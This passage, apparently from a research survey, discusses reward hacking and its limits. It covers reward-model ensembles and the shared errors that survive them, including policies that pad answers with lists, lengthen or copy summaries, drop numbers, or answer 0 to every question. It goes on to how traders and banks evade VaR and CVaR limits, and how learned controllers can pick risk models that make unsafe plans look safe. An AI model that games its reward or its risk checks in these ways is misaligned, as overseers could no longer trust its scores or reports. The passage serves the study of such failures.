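The returns are also difficult to interpret. The discounted policy had a true return of −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary algorithm. An agent that wandered for the full 40 steps without reaching the goal, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, would also get −4.0. Yet the policy's observed return was 9.1, which would fit an agent that went almost straight to the goal. Singha defines the alignment gap as the absolute difference between the true and observed returns and reports it as 3.2, but the published returns differ by 13.1. The gap for the ordinary algorithm was 77.6,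 so a gap of 13.1 would be a reduction of 83%, not the reported 96%.

The formula also has a problem with negative values. With λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, as in the experiments, the denominator is 1 plus the two disagreements. A loss of 5 with no disagreement scores −5. An expected loss of 10 with a total disagreement of 3 scores −2.5, so the agent prefers the larger, less certain loss. Singha proves that greater uncertainty lowers an action's score only when its estimated value is positive.

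Even with positive values, the discount depends on disagreement among the raters or the value estimates. If every rater overlooks the term missing from policy C's cost, and every value estimate is trained on their ratings, the estimates can all converge on the same wrong value, leaving C with almost no discount.

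## Why does taking the lowest of several reward scores leave some hacks in place?

An ensemble of reward models is a small uncertainty set. Each model is one guess at the true reward, and the lowest score is the worst case over those guesses. The guesses come from training the same kind of model several times, so nobody has to list features or guess a correlation. But taking the lowest score protects only against errors that the models don't all share.

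### Three ways to combine the scores

A reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other. The usual method sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 at 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), where r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores, and adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Researchers build an ensemble by repeating the training with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data.

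*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the scores. The first takes their mean, and the second takes their minimum (worst-case optimisation). The third penalises disagreement by subtracting λ times the variance of the scores from their mean. The table applies these rules to made-up scores from five models, with λ = 0.5.

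| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3, 3, 2, 4, 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 16 | 4 | 1 | −14 | 1 |
| Fools every model | 8, 9, 8, 7, 8 | 8 | 7 | 7.8 | 1 |

If only the first two responses are available, the mean picks the one that fools a single model, while the minimum and the penalised mean pick the good one. If the policy can also produce the response that fools every model, all three rules pick it.

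The minimum of several reward scores needs a common zero point, like the worst case over reward functions in the previous section. The training formula doesn't provide one, because it depends only on the difference between two scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

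### What different seeds fixed

Coste and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label the training pairs and later to measure the true reward. They trained five smaller reward models on these labels, either as given or with 25% flipped at random.

The researchers then optimised a language model against the ensemble using best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, with n as high as 12,500. They also trained the model against the ensemble with PPO. In both cases they checked for over-optimisation, where the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls.

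With best-of-n sampling, no over-optimisation appeared under the minimum or the penalised mean, but the plain mean still led to it when the labels were noisy. The ensembles' final true scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

With PPO, taking the minimum or the penalised mean of the reward scores reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which significantly reduced its performance.

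The test favoured ensembles because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final grades, and the only labelling errors were random. Human raters may share a mistake, such as preferring longer answers, and every reward model trained on their labels can learn it.

### Five hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and varied the models more. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data. Their scores differed on responses that one of them had scored highest, and differed more between models from different pretraining runs. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate the same responses.

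In summarising Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the models had different fine-tuning seeds, and to 90% when they had different pretraining seeds. Taking the lowest score generally worked less well than other ways of combining the scores, although cautious rules did slightly better than the mean with smaller models on this task.

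The researchers also found five changes in behaviour that the ensembles did not prevent:

- An assistant trained to be helpful put about half its answers in list form, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- Those summaries also copied about twice as much text from the post.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
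- The news summaries also left out numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the training data give the reward models little information about responses far from those people compared. The models can then all extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so they disagree least where disagreement would be most useful as a warning. The published curves, however, show policies trained on the mean score. For lists, only three of the five reward models produced the 50% rate on their own, so taking the lowest score might have limited that change.

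### What later work found

Both studies are now old, and their reward models had at most about 3 billion parameters, but later work supports the more cautious conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on several language models' evaluations of its answers. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother, but with long training the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell. The policy had found templates of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

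Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from a single model by training a reward model with several specialised parts and then merging them. Their best versions generally reached higher true scores than ensembles of four models combined by the mean, the minimum or a penalised mean, but those scores still fell after a peak. The reward models in the comparison were weak. On one test of choosing the more helpful of two answers, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a single model was right 44.6% of the time, the ensembles about 55% and the best merged model 57.6%. The model that measured true scores had learned from the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the reward models' errors.

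*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a more extreme example, in which a language model was rewarded for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts. It learned to answer 0 to every question, even after working out the correct answer, and received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still takes the lowest of several learned rewards and treats each as an independent estimate of the truth.

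### Shared error and effective size

Suppose model j scores a response at q + s + u_j, where q is the true quality, s is an error that all the models make and u_j is model j's own error. Then

min_j (q + s + u_j) = q + s + min_j u_j

Taking the minimum can reduce the effect of the models' own errors, but it keeps all of s. The same translation invariance left a constant measurement error in place in the section on simulators. The penalised mean also keeps all of s, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change their variance.

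Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much an ensemble's mean is worth when errors overlap. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. (A judge here can be a reward model or a language model asked to grade.) Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 1.8. A hundred count as 1.98, and no number of them counts as more than 2, because the formula approaches 1/ρ.

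Measurements of real judges give similar figures. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine language models, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when they all agreed.

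The formula for effective size covers the mean and, with a small change, any other fixed weighted average, but not the minimum. If each judge's error is normally distributed with a variance of 1, half of it shared across judges, the error of the ten-judge mean has a variance of 0.55, while the error of the minimum has a variance of about 0.67. The minimum also lowers every response's score by the same average amount, about 1.1, which doesn't improve the ranking. Under these assumptions, the minimum is equivalent to a noisier mean. It has an advantage when judges disagree much more about some responses than others, as with the response that fooled one model.

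### How search enlarges the error

A policy that tries many responses and keeps the one with the highest score is subject to the optimiser's curse. Afrin and Shihab bound its effect on a search over K candidates. They assume that large errors in the ensemble's mean are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The chance that one candidate's error exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2v).
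2. The chance that at least one of K candidates has an error above t is at most K times that.
3. This product becomes small only when t is larger than √(2v log K).
4. The error of the chosen response can't exceed the largest error among the candidates, so its expected value is at most √(2v log K).

On average, the chosen response's true quality is at most twice that amount below the best candidate's. The table gives the bound on the chosen response's error when each judge's error has a variance of 1 and the correlation is 0.5.

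| Judges | 32 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 2.76 |
| Unlimited | 1.86 | 2.63 |

At this correlation, adding more judges can at most halve the variance of the error. Squaring the number of candidates, K, doubles log K, which cancels that improvement. The bound is therefore the same for an unlimited panel scoring 1,024 candidates as for one judge scoring 32.

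These are upper limits. Like the effective size, they apply to the mean and other fixed weighted averages, not to the minimum. They also require the assumption about errors to hold throughout the search. Reinforcement learning can violate that assumption by moving the policy towards responses that the judges systematically overrate.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Suppose three judges each give a response a score of 8. The scores would be the same whether its quality is 8 and the judges made no error, or its quality is 1 and they all overrated it by 7.

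Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this example. If we add an amount h to each response's supposed quality and subtract it from the supposed shared error, where h can vary between responses but averages zero, every judge's score stays the same. So do the mean, the minimum, the amount of disagreement and any other statistic calculated from the scores. Unlike the effective-size formula and the search bound, this result covers the minimum. Adding more judges doesn't help, because the same change can be made to their errors. Detecting a shared error requires either outside information about quality or an assumption about the form of the errors.

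### A test with known answers

Afrin and Shihab also tested real reward models on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers exactly. A small language model wrote 32 candidate answers to each of 120 test problems. Five reward models from three families scored the candidates, and each rule chose one answer per problem.

| Rule | Correct answers chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
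| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty on disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on measured error correlations | 13 |

Only 44 of the problems had a correct candidate, so even the best rules missed 31 of them. The differences between the rules were too small to distinguish from chance. Panels of five models chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model, averaged over all possible panels (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

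The rules differed more in how much they overrated their choices. Every alternative except the weights based on error correlations, including the best single model and the minimum, overrated its choices more than the mean did. The minimum's extra caution therefore did not make its scores more trustworthy. This was one task with a very weak language model, whose answers were correct only about 3% of the time. A stronger model might make different kinds of errors.

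### A theorem that assumes the shared error away

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) reaches a much more optimistic result for a policy trained on the mean of n reward models with a KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the true reward. The gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so four times as many models would halve it.

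The theorem assumes that the reward models are independent draws from a distribution whose mean is the true reward for every prompt and response. This makes the shared error s zero. The correlation ρ is then also zero, so the two papers agree in this case. Under Afrin and Shihab's formula, J judges are equivalent to J independent judges, and the typical error of their mean also shrinks as J^(−1/2).

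Averaging more judges helps much less when they share some of their error. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1. With no shared error, the mean of ten judges has an error of 0.32 and the mean of a hundred has an error of 0.10. If half the variance is shared, those errors rise to 0.74 and 0.71, and adding more judges can't bring the error below 0.707.

Independent training seeds are not enough to satisfy the assumption. If the raters overrate long answers, each training run can learn to do the same, and the average of infinitely many runs will still overrate them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call their assumptions mild, but list this one among the paper's limitations and leave systematic bias to future work.

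Their paper also shows why a shared error is more dangerous when the KL penalty is weak. The best policy under a penalty of weight λ multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the response's score. If every model overrates a response by 1, its odds relative to a correctly rated response are too high by a factor of e^(1/λ), which is about 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. An ensemble doesn't change this factor, which helps explain why a KL penalty can still be useful alongside one.

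### Building more varied judges

Reducing the correlation between judges raises their effective number more than adding judges does. At a correlation of 0.5, going from ten judges to twenty raises the effective number only from 1.8 to 1.9. Keeping ten judges and reducing the correlation to 0.2 raises it to 3.6.

Eisenstein and colleagues showed that pretraining reward models separately can reduce shared errors, but this is expensive. Using models from different developers is cheaper. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. On one dataset the model family made a clear difference, yet the ten judges were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones. Designers therefore need to measure which errors overlap on responses that the optimised policy produces, rather than assume that models with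 different names make independent errors.

### Checking against something outside the ensemble

An exact verifier, such as a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs tests on code, can expose an error that every judge shares. It would catch a model that answers 0 to everything. But many tasks have no exact verifier, and checking the final answer doesn't test the reasoning. Verifiers can also be uninformative when the policy is weak. On a set of programming problems, the language model that Afrin and Shihab used passed none of the tests, so every answer received the same result.

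For open-ended tasks, researchers often use another learned judge's score as the reference for measuring error. Subtracting that score from each ensemble member's score puts the judge's mistakes into every measured error, where they look exactly like errors the members share. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, noise in the reference score raised the measured variance of the ensemble's error from 0.62 to 1.63, although the ensemble had not changed. Four of their real reward models counted as only about 1.5 models when measured against a learned judge, and some of that apparent overlap may come from the judge.

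A researcher can solve this problem by measuring the ensemble's error against two yardsticks with independent errors and calculating the covariance of the two results. The yardsticks' errors then cancel on average. In the simulation, this gave 0.62, close to the true value. Finding two independent yardsticks is harder. On open-ended prompts, two learned judges from different families had a rank correlation of −0.21, so they tended slightly to put the answers in opposite orders.

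Outside measurements can also require a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab used exact answers and a second measure to calculate a guaranteed limit on the ensemble's error. Their method covers the minimum as well as the mean. With 80 pairs of responses, the limit was never tighter than what the range of the scores already implied. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

Fresh labels can improve the reward model itself. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of training with a gold reward model in place of human raters. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from the original language model each round was the most robust method, although it limited how far the policy could improve. With real raters, new labels can also repeat an old bias.

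Finding a common hack may take far fewer labels than guaranteeing a limit on the error, because optimisation makes the hack more frequent. Lists appear in 8% of answers in the preference data, so a random sample of five answers has a 34% chance of containing one. After training, lists appear in 50% of answers, and the chance rises to 97%. A reviewer who reads a few of the optimised policy's answers is therefore likely to see the change, but still has to decide whether it is an improvement.

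## Can an agent obey a tail-risk limit and still take the risk it was meant to prevent?

A risk score can also serve as a limit, leaving an agent free to pursue its own aims as long as its score stays below a set level. Most research on such limits comes from finance, where banks impose them on traders and regulators impose them on banks. The measured risk is then a proxy for the true objective of avoiding ruinous losses.

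Traders have a reason to exploit this proxy. They share in profits through bonuses, but a trader who brings down the bank loses only a job and perhaps a reputation. In *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, Armstrong and Brigo (2017) point out that risking enormous losses can be rational for such a trader, and for a limited-liability company that uses other people's money.

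### Losses beyond the threshold

Suppose a plan costs nothing to enter, gains 6 with probability 0.99 and loses 50 with probability 0.01. Its VaR at the 10% level is −6, meaning a gain of 6. VaR doesn't measure the size of losses beyond its threshold, so a trader under a VaR limit can take on the risk of a loss of any size if it is rare enough, and other people will often pay the trader to take that risk from them.

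Basak and Shapiro showed in 2001 that a VaR limit can make extreme losses worse even when the trader dislikes risk. To meet the limit, the trader has to reduce losses in some scenarios. The trader does this most cheaply by accepting larger losses in the scenarios where protection costs most, which are the ones where the trader was already losing most.

Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, quote the Basel Committee's reason for proposing a switch from VaR to CVaR in 2012, which was VaR's inability to capture "tail risk". CVaR does take the size of the loss into account. The worst 10% of the plan's outcomes consist of the 1% chance of losing 50 and a 9% chance of gaining 6, so

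CVaR = (0.01 × 50 − 0.09 × 6)/0.10 = −0.4

The plan passes a limit of zero, but it would fail if the possible loss were greater than 54. The VaR limit allowed a loss of any size.

### Making the loss rarer

CVaR weights each loss by its probability, so a trader can risk a much larger loss and stay within the limit by making that loss rarer. With the gain fixed at 6, the table shows the largest loss that passes a CVaR limit of zero. The last column assumes that the trader loses a job worth 20 in a disaster, however much the firm loses.

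| Probability of the loss | Largest loss allowed | Trader's own expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 594 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% | 5,994 | 0.002 |

The trader prefers the last row, which is the one that could do the firm most harm.

Armstrong and Brigo use this kind of two-outcome plan to prove that a CVaR limit can make no difference to the best expected result such a trader can achieve. They increase the loss as its probability shrinks towards zero, at a rate that keeps the plan within the limit.

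The proof needs two conditions. The first is that the trader's dislike of a loss grows more slowly than the loss, for example with its square root. This covers traders whose personal losses have a ceiling. It also covers the S-shaped preferences that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979, in which people avoid risk when they are ahead and seek it when they are behind. The second is that the market price of insurance against an outcome can exceed the outcome's probability by an arbitrarily large factor. The Black–Scholes model, which is a standard way to price options, meets this condition whenever a stock's expected return differs from the interest rate.

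### Making the plan bigger

A trader can also keep the probabilities fixed and increase the size of the plan.

| Size | Gain | Possible loss | CVaR, worst 10% | Average squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 50 | −0.4 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 500 | −4 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 6,000 | 50,000 | −400 | 25,000,000 |

At a thousand times its original size, the plan could lose 50,000, yet it meets the limit of zero by a wider margin than before. Tightening the limit to −10 makes matters worse, because the trader would have to make the plan at least 25 times larger to meet it. By contrast, a quadratic penalty on losses rises a millionfold when the plan grows a thousandfold.

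The cause is positive homogeneity, which means that multiplying a position by λ multiplies its score by λ. A coherent risk measure must have this property, along with monotonicity, translation invariance, subadditivity and a score of zero for holding nothing. CVaR and the worst-case score are coherent. VaR is positively homogeneous but not coherent, because it is not subadditive.

Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, give an exact condition for when a limit of this kind fails. For a risk measure ρ, they define a ρ-arbitrage as a position X that

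- costs nothing or less,
- has a score ρ(X) of zero or less, and
- has some chance of making a gain.

They prove that a limit based on a coherent ρ fails to restrain a limited-liability trader if and only if the market offers a ρ-arbitrage. A limit fails if the trader's expected gain, with every loss counted as zero, has no upper bound on any budget, even a negative one. This trader is the most reckless kind, so a limit that fails here may still restrain a more careful one.

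One direction of the proof takes a single line. If the trader already holds Y and adds λ units of a ρ-arbitrage X, then

ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y)

The first step uses subadditivity and positive homogeneity, and the second uses ρ(X) ≤ 0. The measured risk never rises, however large λ becomes. The same argument applies to the price, so the trader can keep adding X without limit.

For the other direction, suppose the limit fails. The trader can then find a permitted position with an arbitrarily large expected gain, even after setting aside enough cash to bring its risk score to zero. The position and the cash together form a ρ-arbitrage.

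The theorem assumes that the trader can buy or sell any quantity without moving prices, though the buying and selling prices may differ. In a real market, someone trying to trade a thousand times the usual amount would probably run out of willing counterparties.

Positive homogeneity is harmless when every risky position has a positive score. The example plan has a CVaR of 5.2 over the worst 5% of outcomes, so a limit of 52 would restrict the trader to ten units of it. Whether a CVaR limit works therefore depends on which positions are available in the market as well as on the limit.

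### When does the market offer such a plan?

The example plan amounts to selling insurance. The trader collects a premium of 6 and promises to pay 56 if an event with a 1% probability occurs. The premium is 10.7% of the payout, so the buyer pays 10.7 times the expected payout.

In the dual form of CVaR from the section on tail risk, an adversary may multiply a scenario's probability by at most 1/α, which is 10 when α is 10%. The promise then has an expected payout of 5.6, which is 0.4 less than the premium, so the CVaR is −0.4. At α = 5%, the adversary can multiply the probability by 20, and the plan fails.

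Armstrong and Brigo prove the general version for a market where traders can buy and sell insurance against every outcome. Ignoring interest, a position that defeats a CVaR limit exists exactly when the price of insurance against some outcomes is at least 1/α times their probability. In the Black–Scholes model, the ratio of price to probability has no upper bound if the stock's expected return differs from the interest rate, so such a position exists however small α is.

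CVaR limits work better in simpler markets. If all returns follow a normal distribution, a CVaR limit over the worst 1% fails only when some portfolio has a Sharpe ratio of at least 2.665. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the interest rate, divided by the standard deviation. Armstrong and Brigo consider such a high ratio unrealistic for investments of a year or less. *Mean-ρ portfolio selection and ρ-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) also finds that this kind of limit becomes ineffective when the Sharpe ratio is too high.

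Armstrong and Brigo also ran a test with real buying and selling prices for options on the S&P 500 share index, taken on each day of one week in February 2014. All the options expired on 22 March. They used an optimiser to search for a portfolio that cost nothing and had a negative CVaR, and looked for the smallest α at which one existed.

This required a model of where the index might be in March. They tried two:

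- **A model fitted to past returns.** This was a GARCH model, in which volatility changes over time in response to recent price movements. They simulated a million returns and ran the whole calculation twice. The smallest α ranged from below 0.01% to 0.39%.
- **A model fitted to option prices.** This combined two normal distributions. The smallest α was below 0.01% on all five days.

A CVaR limit over the worst 1% would therefore have failed on every day under either model. But this may be due as much to the models as to the market. The two GARCH runs disagreed widely on some days. For 11 February, one gave 0.29% and the other gave less than 0.01%, and a 0.01% tail contains only 100 of the million simulated returns. The optimiser also chose its portfolio using the same returns it used to calculate CVaR, which favours portfolios whose disasters happen to be missing from the sample.

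The second model has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't fit the option prices perfectly. A perfect fit would have ruled out ρ-arbitrage, because every costless portfolio would then have had an average gain of zero or less, and CVaR is never lower than the average loss. The ρ-arbitrage must have come from the remaining differences between the model and the market. Armstrong and Brigo say they didn't intend this model to be realistic and wanted to see whether the problem persisted when the model was close to market prices. A risk manager who relied on it would still have approved those portfolios.

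### Limits that grow faster than the position

Herdegen and colleagues call a risk measure sensitive to large losses if every position that can lose money becomes unacceptable when scaled up enough. They show that a positively homogeneous measure has this property only if it rejects every position that could lose money, whatever its size. A bank under that rule would have to be certain of staying solvent, which they expect would mean higher fees and lower interest on savings for its customers.

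CVaR lacks the property because gains in some scenarios can offset losses in others. Herdegen and colleagues object to this offsetting in bank regulation, because depositors bear the losses but don't share in the gains. CVaR lacks the property only for positions with a positive expected return, but these are the ones that traders look for.

Herdegen and Khan (2022) similarly conclude in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures* that a positively homogeneous risk measure chosen before the market is known cannot rule out ρ-arbitrage unless it is as conservative as the worst-case measure.

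One solution is for the risk manager to limit expected utility by capping the average of a penalty that grows more than proportionally with losses, such as their square. If the cap on the average squared loss is 100, the trader can hold at most two units of the example plan. Armstrong and Brigo prove that in a market with finitely many assets, such a limit fails only if there is a true arbitrage, a position that costs nothing, can't lose and might gain. The penalty can raise losses to any power above 1.

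Another solution is a convex risk measure, which drops positive homogeneity but still rewards diversification. Doubling a position at least doubles its score and may do more. One well-known example scores an uncertain cost Z by

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θZ)]

where θ controls the degree of caution. With θ = 0.01, the example plan scores −5.3 at its original size and passes a limit of zero. It continues to pass up to about seven times that size. At ten times it scores 71, and at a thousand times about 49,500, close to its worst possible loss of 50,000.

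The last figure illustrates the condition Herdegen and Khan found for convex measures. As a position grows, its score per unit must approach its worst-case loss per unit. They also propose Loss Sensitive Expected Shortfall, a measure that meets this condition and is no harder to compute than CVaR.

The main argument for positive homogeneity is that it treats large and small firms in proportion to their size. Artzner and colleagues, who introduced coherent risk measures in 1999, defended subadditivity by arguing that without it a firm might split in two to reduce its capital requirement. Armstrong and Brigo reply that larger institutions should face stricter limits because they ought to be better at managing risk.

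That reply doesn't remove the incentive to split. If each of a thousand subsidiaries holds one unit of the example plan, each has an average squared loss of 25 and stays under the limit of 100. If the same event causes all their losses, the group can still lose 50,000. A limit on a measure that grows faster than the position, such as squared loss, has to apply to the group's total.

### Re-imposing the limit at every moment

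The results so far concern a limit on the risk of the final outcome, which the risk manager calculates once. Trading desks usually measure their risk at least daily. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) studies a trader who divides money between one stock and a safe bond, and whose CVaR must stay below a limit R at every moment. The risk manager calculates CVaR by assuming that the amount in the stock stays fixed for a short window.

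Suppose the interest rate is zero and the amount in the stock is Π. Over a window of length Δ, the average gain is μΠΔ and the standard deviation is σ|Π|√Δ, where μ is the stock's expected return and σ its volatility. The limit is then

E_α σ|Π|√Δ − μΠΔ ≤ R

where E_α is the CVaR of a standard normal distribution, 2.665 for the worst 1%. This inequality puts a ceiling on the size of Π in both directions, bought or sold short, only if

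|μ|/σ < E_α/√Δ

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the dynamic limit restrains a trader with S-shaped preferences exactly when this condition, or its equivalent with interest, holds. The condition doesn't include R, so lowering R can't fix a limit with the wrong window or α. In their numerical example, the window is 30 trading days in a 250-day year, so the right-hand side is 7.7. The stock's Sharpe ratio is only 0.6, so the limit restrains the trader.

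It works because it limits how much stock the trader can hold. A trader using only the stock would sometimes need an enormous holding to reproduce a bet with a tiny chance of a huge loss, and the limit forbids that. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that a plain ceiling on the holding is enough, without any measure of risk.

A limit can restrain the trader in this sense and still be too loose. With R equal to the trader's starting capital, the inequality allows a holding of 4.7 times that capital. In the numerical example, once R exceeded about 130% of the capital, a risk-averse manager would have preferred the trader to do nothing.

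The protection disappears if the trader can buy and sell options directly. An option position can expose the trader to a rare, huge loss without a large stock holding today. If the market moves and the measured risk approaches the limit, the trader replaces the position with one well within the limit. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a trader can do this and still achieve any expected result possible without the limit. For traders who use options, they suggest expected-utility limits or stress tests, which calculate the loss in chosen scenarios.

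### Banks that supply their own risk model

These limits all assume that the probabilities are right. In practice, many regulators let large banks estimate their own risks, and a bank with higher estimates must fund itself with more of its shareholders' money, known as equity capital.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) compares the VaR that large American, European and Canadian banks reported for their trading with their later losses, using 497 observations from 2002 to 2013, each covering one bank in one quarter. If a bank's reported 1% VaR is accurate, its daily loss should exceed that figure on about one trading day in a hundred, or 0.63 times a quarter, no matter how much risk the bank takes.

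Banks' losses exceeded their reported VaR an average of 0.54 times per quarter, so their models looked accurate overall. But the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 0.15 in 2010–2013, compared with 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007–2009. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, its losses exceeded its reported VaR 1.17 more times during that quarter, controlling for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank at once.

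Weak banks might have had worse models during the crisis. To test this, Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the Basel rules. A bank with up to four breaches in a year is in the green zone, and one with five to nine is in the yellow zone, where it faces closer supervision and may need more capital. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone already faces many of these consequences, so it has less to lose from another breach. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality seems unlikely to change suddenly between four and five breaches, although a fifth breach may be a sign of a worse model.

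The zones are also weak at detecting a bank that understates its VaR. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone over 250 independent trading days. The count ignores the size of each breach, so it can't detect a trader who takes on the risk of rare, enormous losses beyond the threshold.

Begley and colleagues found that when a bank had little equity, its reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility, so the models' assumptions about volatility may be one mechanism. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods for calculating VaR. These methods can differ in the type of simulation, the holding period and the amount of past data.

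Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied ordinary loans instead of trading. From 2007, large German banks could use their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default to set the capital they had to hold. Regulators approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under the new rules and others under the old ones, where its estimates had no effect on capital.

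The same company often had loans of both kinds from different banks, and each bank estimated the company's probability of defaulting within a year. Estimates for the same company in the same year were 22–29% lower under the new rules. Interest rates on loans under the new rules were similar or higher, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were no safer. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

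The gap was larger for banks short of capital, and for safer borrowers, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. However, the banks did not significantly lower their estimates when an existing loan moved to the new rules. The errors were worse for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it. Behn and colleagues conclude that the rules changed the banks' incentives and made their models less accurate, "akin to Goodhart's law", though they acknowledge other interpretations are possible.

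### What carries over to physical control

A controller of physical equipment usually can't meet its CVaR limit by making a risky plan a thousand times larger, because the equipment limits its actions. A valve can't open beyond 100%, and a 20-megawatt battery can't sell 20 gigawatts. These bounds play the same role as the ceiling on stock holdings in the study of dynamic limits.

An actuator's bound limits the size of an action, but a small action can have a large consequence. Opening the wrong valve a little may be enough to ruin a batch of chemicals. The bound also applies to one device at a time, so a thousand batteries that each satisfy their own limit can all fail in the same heatwave.

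An error in the controller's risk model can let a plan pass both a CVaR limit and a quadratic penalty when it should fail them. Suppose the loss of 50 in the example plan really has a probability of 5%. The plan's CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is then 22, far above the limit of zero. If the controller's model puts the probability at 1%, the calculated CVaR is −0.4 and the plan passes. The same error reduces the average squared loss from 125 to 25, below the quadratic penalty's cap of 100.

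This can happen without any intention to deceive. If a learning algorithm adjusts the risk model and the plan together, and its reward depends only on profit, it will favour models that make profitable plans look safe. Requiring the model to fit every recorded transition, as Zanon and Gros do, doesn't help if the disaster hasn't happened yet. An event with a 1% chance of happening at each decision will be missing from about 37% of records of 100 independent decisions.

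A controller can also influence the data by choosing where to operate. If it enters conditions where its model is wrong only when doing so becomes profitable, the data will support the model until then. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the scenario generator out of the controller's training and by testing the controller in conditions it didn't choose.
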